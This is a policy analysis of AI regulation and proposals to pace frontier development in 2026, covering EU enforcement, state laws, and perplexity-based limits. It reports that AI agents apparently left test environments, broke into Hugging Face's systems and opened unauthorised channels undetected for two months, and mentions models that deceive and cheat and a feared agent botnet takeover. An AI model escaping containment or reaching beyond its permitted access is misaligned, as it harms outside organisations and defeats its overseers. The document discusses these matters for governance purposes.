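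Duties on companies last longer than duties on models, because a company remains under the law when it replaces its product. California places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This keeps universities and small firms out, but it doesn't solve the efficiency problem, because a company must also have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that stays below that compute line isn't covered, however large it is. Requiring only one of the two conditions would close that gap, but it would also cover some large companies whose models pose little danger. The revenue test also relies on last year's figure, so it can miss a start-up that trains a powerful model before it has sold anything.

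Expiry dates force legislators to review a rule, which suits a subject where evidence arrives late. But a political dispute can delay renewal and let the rule lapse. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

Disclosure rules are the easiest for legislators to write because they don't require knowing in advance which models or abilities are dangerous. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and New York will allow 72 hours. But developers can take months to discover an incident. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal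 test. The agents first opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not detect this until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Neither state's deadline would have started to run in those two months.

The most durable design would probably combine several of these. The regulator can use a low compute threshold to identify early which models to look at, duties on the company can cover what it does between releases, and incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. The regulator would still need the power to change the thresholds and enough staff to notice when they need changing.

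### The EU tries out its new powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission had occasion to use these powers almost at once. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left their test environments during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the case as the first enforcement test of the rules. As of 6 December, the Commission was still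 assessing the replies, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

That would be about five months after OpenAI discovered its breach. In the meantime, the company released two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so an investigation into what one model could do would already be partly out of date. Whether the company contains its tests properly matters just as much for the next model, because it concerns the company's conduct.

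The law may not cover that conduct, though lawyers disagree, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased model in an internal test appears to fit that description.

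There are two ways to argue the opposite. First, if the company was already selling the model, the pre-market period had ended, so the Commission needs to establish which models ran in each test. Second, the act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies. But the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside. The exemption seems harder to overcome where the model was unreleased, and a court may have to decide.

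This gap will be harder to close than an outdated compute threshold, because the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, subject to objections, but changing the definition requires a new law. The drafters assumed that an AI model becomes dangerous to others when a company puts it on the market. That was reasonable for chatbots that did nothing until a customer typed a question, but it is wrong for agents that can attack strangers during a test. California's law goes further by also requiring the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

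### The duties that the EU postponed

While the Commission gained powers over general-purpose models, companies got more time to comply with the act's rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes it as the first substantive amendment to the act. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

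The Commission had justified the delay partly on the grounds that technical standards were not ready. Companies would have had to meet general requirements, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, without detailed standards for how to implement them. People whose job applications a computer rejects will now wait another 16 months for the promised protections.

Although the amendment was partly a retreat, it also banned further uses of AI and expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025, so the process took about eight months, compared with 40 for the original act. The EU can evidently legislate fast when enough governments and companies want the same thing, and many companies wanted more time. Companies would resist a proposal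 to widen the definition of a general-purpose model much more.

### The danger of legislating too fast

A rule written in a hurry can make an early mistake permanent. EU negotiators, for example, added the 10^25 threshold late in 2023, before reasoning models showed that models could become more capable without larger training runs. Three years later, companies have arranged their compliance around that threshold, and California and New York have based their own laws on the same kind of measure. If the EU had waited a year, it might have chosen a better one.

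It might also have had no rules for general-purpose models when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People who oppose regulation have long argued that technology moves too fast for it. Torreggiani and colleagues cite the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who found that steam-age industrialists said rapid innovation made rules obsolete. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. In the United States, mechanical engineers eventually wrote a common safety code for boilers, which has lasted more than a century because engineers have the job of revising it, now every two years.

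How much a mistake matters depends on how easily legislators can undo it. A useless reporting duty wastes some staff time, but a legislature can drop it fairly easily. A licensing system is harder to remove because companies that have paid for a licence benefit from keeping competitors out. When the evidence is weak, that is a reason to start with rules that produce information, in line with Collingridge's advice. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, including safety evaluations, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

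Rules that only produce information don't stop a dangerous model, and if the danger grows quickly there may be no time to use what they reveal. Five legislators from New York, Illinois and California who worked on the American laws share this worry. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wrote in September that AI advances were likely to outpace government action. They still wanted stronger laws, but in the meantime they asked the companies to agree with one another to slow down and to have outsiders check that they did.

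## Deciding whether to slow development

Most of the remedies so far try to speed up tests, studies and laws. The alternative is for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that the people who study and regulate them can catch up. In 2023 mainly outsiders demanded this, but in 2026 staff and chief executives at the leading AI companies began to demand it too.

### From an option to a plan

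On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, and co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI might soon design its own successors, according to Quartz (2026). They wanted companies and governments to act together in a way others could verify. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found the proposal short on specifics.

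In *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), employees of several companies ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They don't propose a speed, say who should decide, or ask anyone to slow down now. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, gives a good reason for such a limited request. The experts disagreed about how likely runaway progress is, but CSET still thought preparation made sense because the consequences could be extreme.

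The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day and later 1,171. According to akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026), 533 of the original signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267 signed anonymously. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

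In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the security incident at OpenAI that summer. Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis voiced support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster.

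In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What more time would buy

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

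Halving the current pace of development would keep the test of 32-hour tasks described earlier hard for roughly five times as long. If time horizons double every four months, the test stays hard for only one month after evaluators finish it. If they doubled every eight months, it would stay hard for five months, because it would still take three months to build.

Published studies would gain less from a slowdown. The median journal article appears about 17 months after the release of the newest model it tested. At 15 ECI points a year, the frontier moves about 21 points in that time. Halving the pace would cut that to about 10 points, which is still a large gap. Researchers would have time to repeat more studies before the results stopped mattering, but only if they started promptly and chose current models.

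Legislators can amend a law in a year or two, but a major new one takes longer. The EU spent about eight months on its Digital Omnibus amendments and 40 months on the original AI Act.

Even if the frontier advanced more slowly, companies could release new models just as often, with smaller improvements, and change their products' behaviour each time. Anyone studying how chatbots respond to distressed users would then have almost as much retesting to do as before.

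### Why a company hesitates to slow alone

*Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each rank the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as racing while the other slows, both slowing, both racing, and slowing alone. Each company is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would have preferred to slow together.

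Critics find this too convenient. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." He has a point, since companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI reportedly cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and was back at the frontier seven weeks later. But a company that gives up one release can keep working on the next, whereas doing research at half speed for a year would probably set it back far more.

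Companies may also need permission to cooperate, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would require government support.

### Objections to slowing

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would use the time to catch up. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, saw no reason for China to hold back just because American companies did. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the September proposal "fearmongering", and China has no plans to slow down, according to White. The ministry also argued that confrontation and malicious competition harm global AI governance, so it was partly objecting to American motives.

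Chinese officials also worry about AI, however. White reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, described it as a possible threat to the Communist Party because of cyberattacks and biased information. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomes. The agreement does not limit development, but it suggests that the two governments can cooperate on a narrow danger they both recognise.

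Other critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its June statement. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company making the proposal is ahead of its competitors.

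Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on how it works. A licence with expensive paperwork would keep new firms out. A cap on model capability would hold back the leader first and let weaker companies catch up, so it is an odd choice for a leader that wants to shut out competitors. It could still suit a company that expects to lose its lead soon.

Another objection is that the extra time might not be used well. One commenter in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* finds the letter's list of uses "a little vague" and would give priority to much better interpretability (methods for seeing what happens inside a model). Institutions have a mixed record of using time well. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards weren't ready, even though the act had been in force for two years. Medical researchers kept testing old models when newer ones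 were available. Slowing development would give such institutions more time, but it wouldn't give them staff or a reason to hurry.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts the danger itself. In June it pointed out that three years of warnings about extinction and mass unemployment had not come true, and that US unemployment was only 4.3%. This is fair evidence against predictions that AI would quickly eliminate most jobs, but weak evidence about whether people could control AI that builds its own successors, since such AI doesn't exist yet.

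Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can make a permanent catastrophe less likely. If a certain level of technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, a society that spends ten years at that level has a 9.6% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4.9% if it spends five. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety.

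The argument assumes that all technologies speed up together, and it allows exceptions when policy fails badly or the acceleration itself creates danger. Supporters of pacing believe AI is such an exception. They want to slow the growth of AI capabilities while safety research continues at full speed, a case the calculation above doesn't cover. So the disagreement is partly about whether the danger comes from how long a society lives with a technology or from how suddenly it arrives.

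### Institutions as the brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question whether the frontier is the right thing to slow. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles earlier transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

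Kapoor and two colleagues chart opinions on two axes: how seriously someone takes AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI chief executives score high on potential and low on obstacles because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. The researchers put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same corner, since they too treat the models' capabilities as nearly all that matters and rely mainly on slowing their development. People in the opposite corner protect existing professions and rules from change. The researchers want more work that takes both potential and obstacles seriously.

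Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases overlook this delay, and those who point it out often don't ask how to shorten it. Kapoor and colleagues would look for ways to speed up drug testing without making it less safe, such as simulating part of it on a computer.

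They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to relying on it and to defending the status quo for its own sake, as they think opponents of self-driving cars do. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want a broad set of defences. They think the most neglected of these is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down is safer regardless of which model an attacker uses or which country built it.

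Adoption figures support their view that effects spread slowly. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen. The best models improved enormously during the same period, so the effect on profits should have been larger if capability alone determined it.

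The Census Bureau's share counts a bakery and a bank equally, so it doesn't measure how much work AI does. Profits may lag because companies need time to reorganise, in which case the effect of 2026's models will appear in company results in 2027 or 2028. An AI agent that can take over a whole job might also spread faster than a chatbot that requires everyone to change how they work.

### Harms that arrive early

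Some dangers don't depend on how many businesses use AI. One group of criminals with a capable model can attack thousands of organisations that have never adopted it. Someone who uses AI to help make a biological weapon can also harm people who have never used AI. The incident at OpenAI affected outsiders even though the model was being tested inside one company.

Automated AI research needs even fewer adopters. If one leading company gets AI to do most of its research, its models could improve much faster while adoption elsewhere stays at a quarter of businesses. The slow spread of AI through offices and hospitals is therefore reassuring about sudden mass unemployment, but much less so about cyberattacks or loss of control. Resilience is especially helpful against cyberattacks, because defenders can fix weaknesses before a stronger model finds them, but it would help less against an AI system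 that people could no longer control.

### What a limit would measure

To set a deliberate pace, companies need a measure they can compare. Pachocki proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they reached a safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are thinking. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities when the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

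That range is narrow. At the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, 0.156 a year, OpenAI's models would cross it in about seven weeks. At the earlier rate, they would have taken 11 months. So even a small measurement error could bring a limit into force several weeks early or late.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference if both companies used the same text.

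Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own figures. He considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's reply, notes that companies that had reached a pretraining limit would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods.

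Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such unused progress an overhang. If training methods become six times as efficient in a year, as estimated in the previous section, a company could apply the whole gain as soon as the limit ended, and progress would jump. The researchers think a delay is still worthwhile unless the jump does more harm than the extra time did good, and they would prefer to limit research on training methods as well.

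A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three other things to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the feared loss of control than perplexity does. They are also harder to define, as shown by how widely estimates of AI's effect on research speed vary.

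### Checking that companies comply

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options in order of effort, and says the US government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. Amodei would rely on evaluators inside the companies to verify any commitments. METR's stay at Anthropic shows that such evaluators can see a great deal, but that the public may not. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors would also arise in a slowdown, because publishing proof of what a company has held back could help others build it. If only a regulator saw the evidence, everyone else would have to trust the regulator.

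Checks between countries are harder, since a government might not let foreign evaluators into its companies. The usual alternative is to monitor the large data centres that train frontier models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Kaplan's post undermines this idea. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than 10^26 operations, smaller data centres that nobody monitors might soon be enough to train frontier models. A reply on the same page points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the strongest models may have used more.

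Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Inspectors could therefore look at all the computing a company does, including its experiments, not just the final training run. Companies would have to open their records for this, and Anthropic dropped a plan for METR to check how it divides its computing power.

### Evidence that could change minds

Open-ended research is a good test of the disagreement between Amodei and Kapoor's group. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that AI agents produced on their own, and they plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the newer models' papers, the case for slowing automated research will be much stronger. If the agents keep failing while their scores on easily checked tasks keep rising, forecasts based on those scores are probably too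 early.

Amodei also made a prediction that people can partly check. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If no such attack happens by September 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he was predicting a capability rather than an attack. Controlled tests of models' hacking skills and records of how quickly organisations repair their software would be better evidence.

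A sharp rise in the share of companies reporting that AI affects their profit would count against the view that institutions keep change slow. People who fear losing ground to China would need evidence that China has limited its own development, and that inspectors can verify the limit, before supporting a slowdown. Supporters of a slowdown should reconsider if rivals outside an agreement caught up while companies inside it made little progress on safety.

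The doubt about institutions is the easiest to test because it would take only a short slowdown. Companies could agree to stop advancing capabilities for three months and publish beforehand a list of the tests, repeat studies and security work they expected to finish. Outsiders could then check how much of that work was finished.
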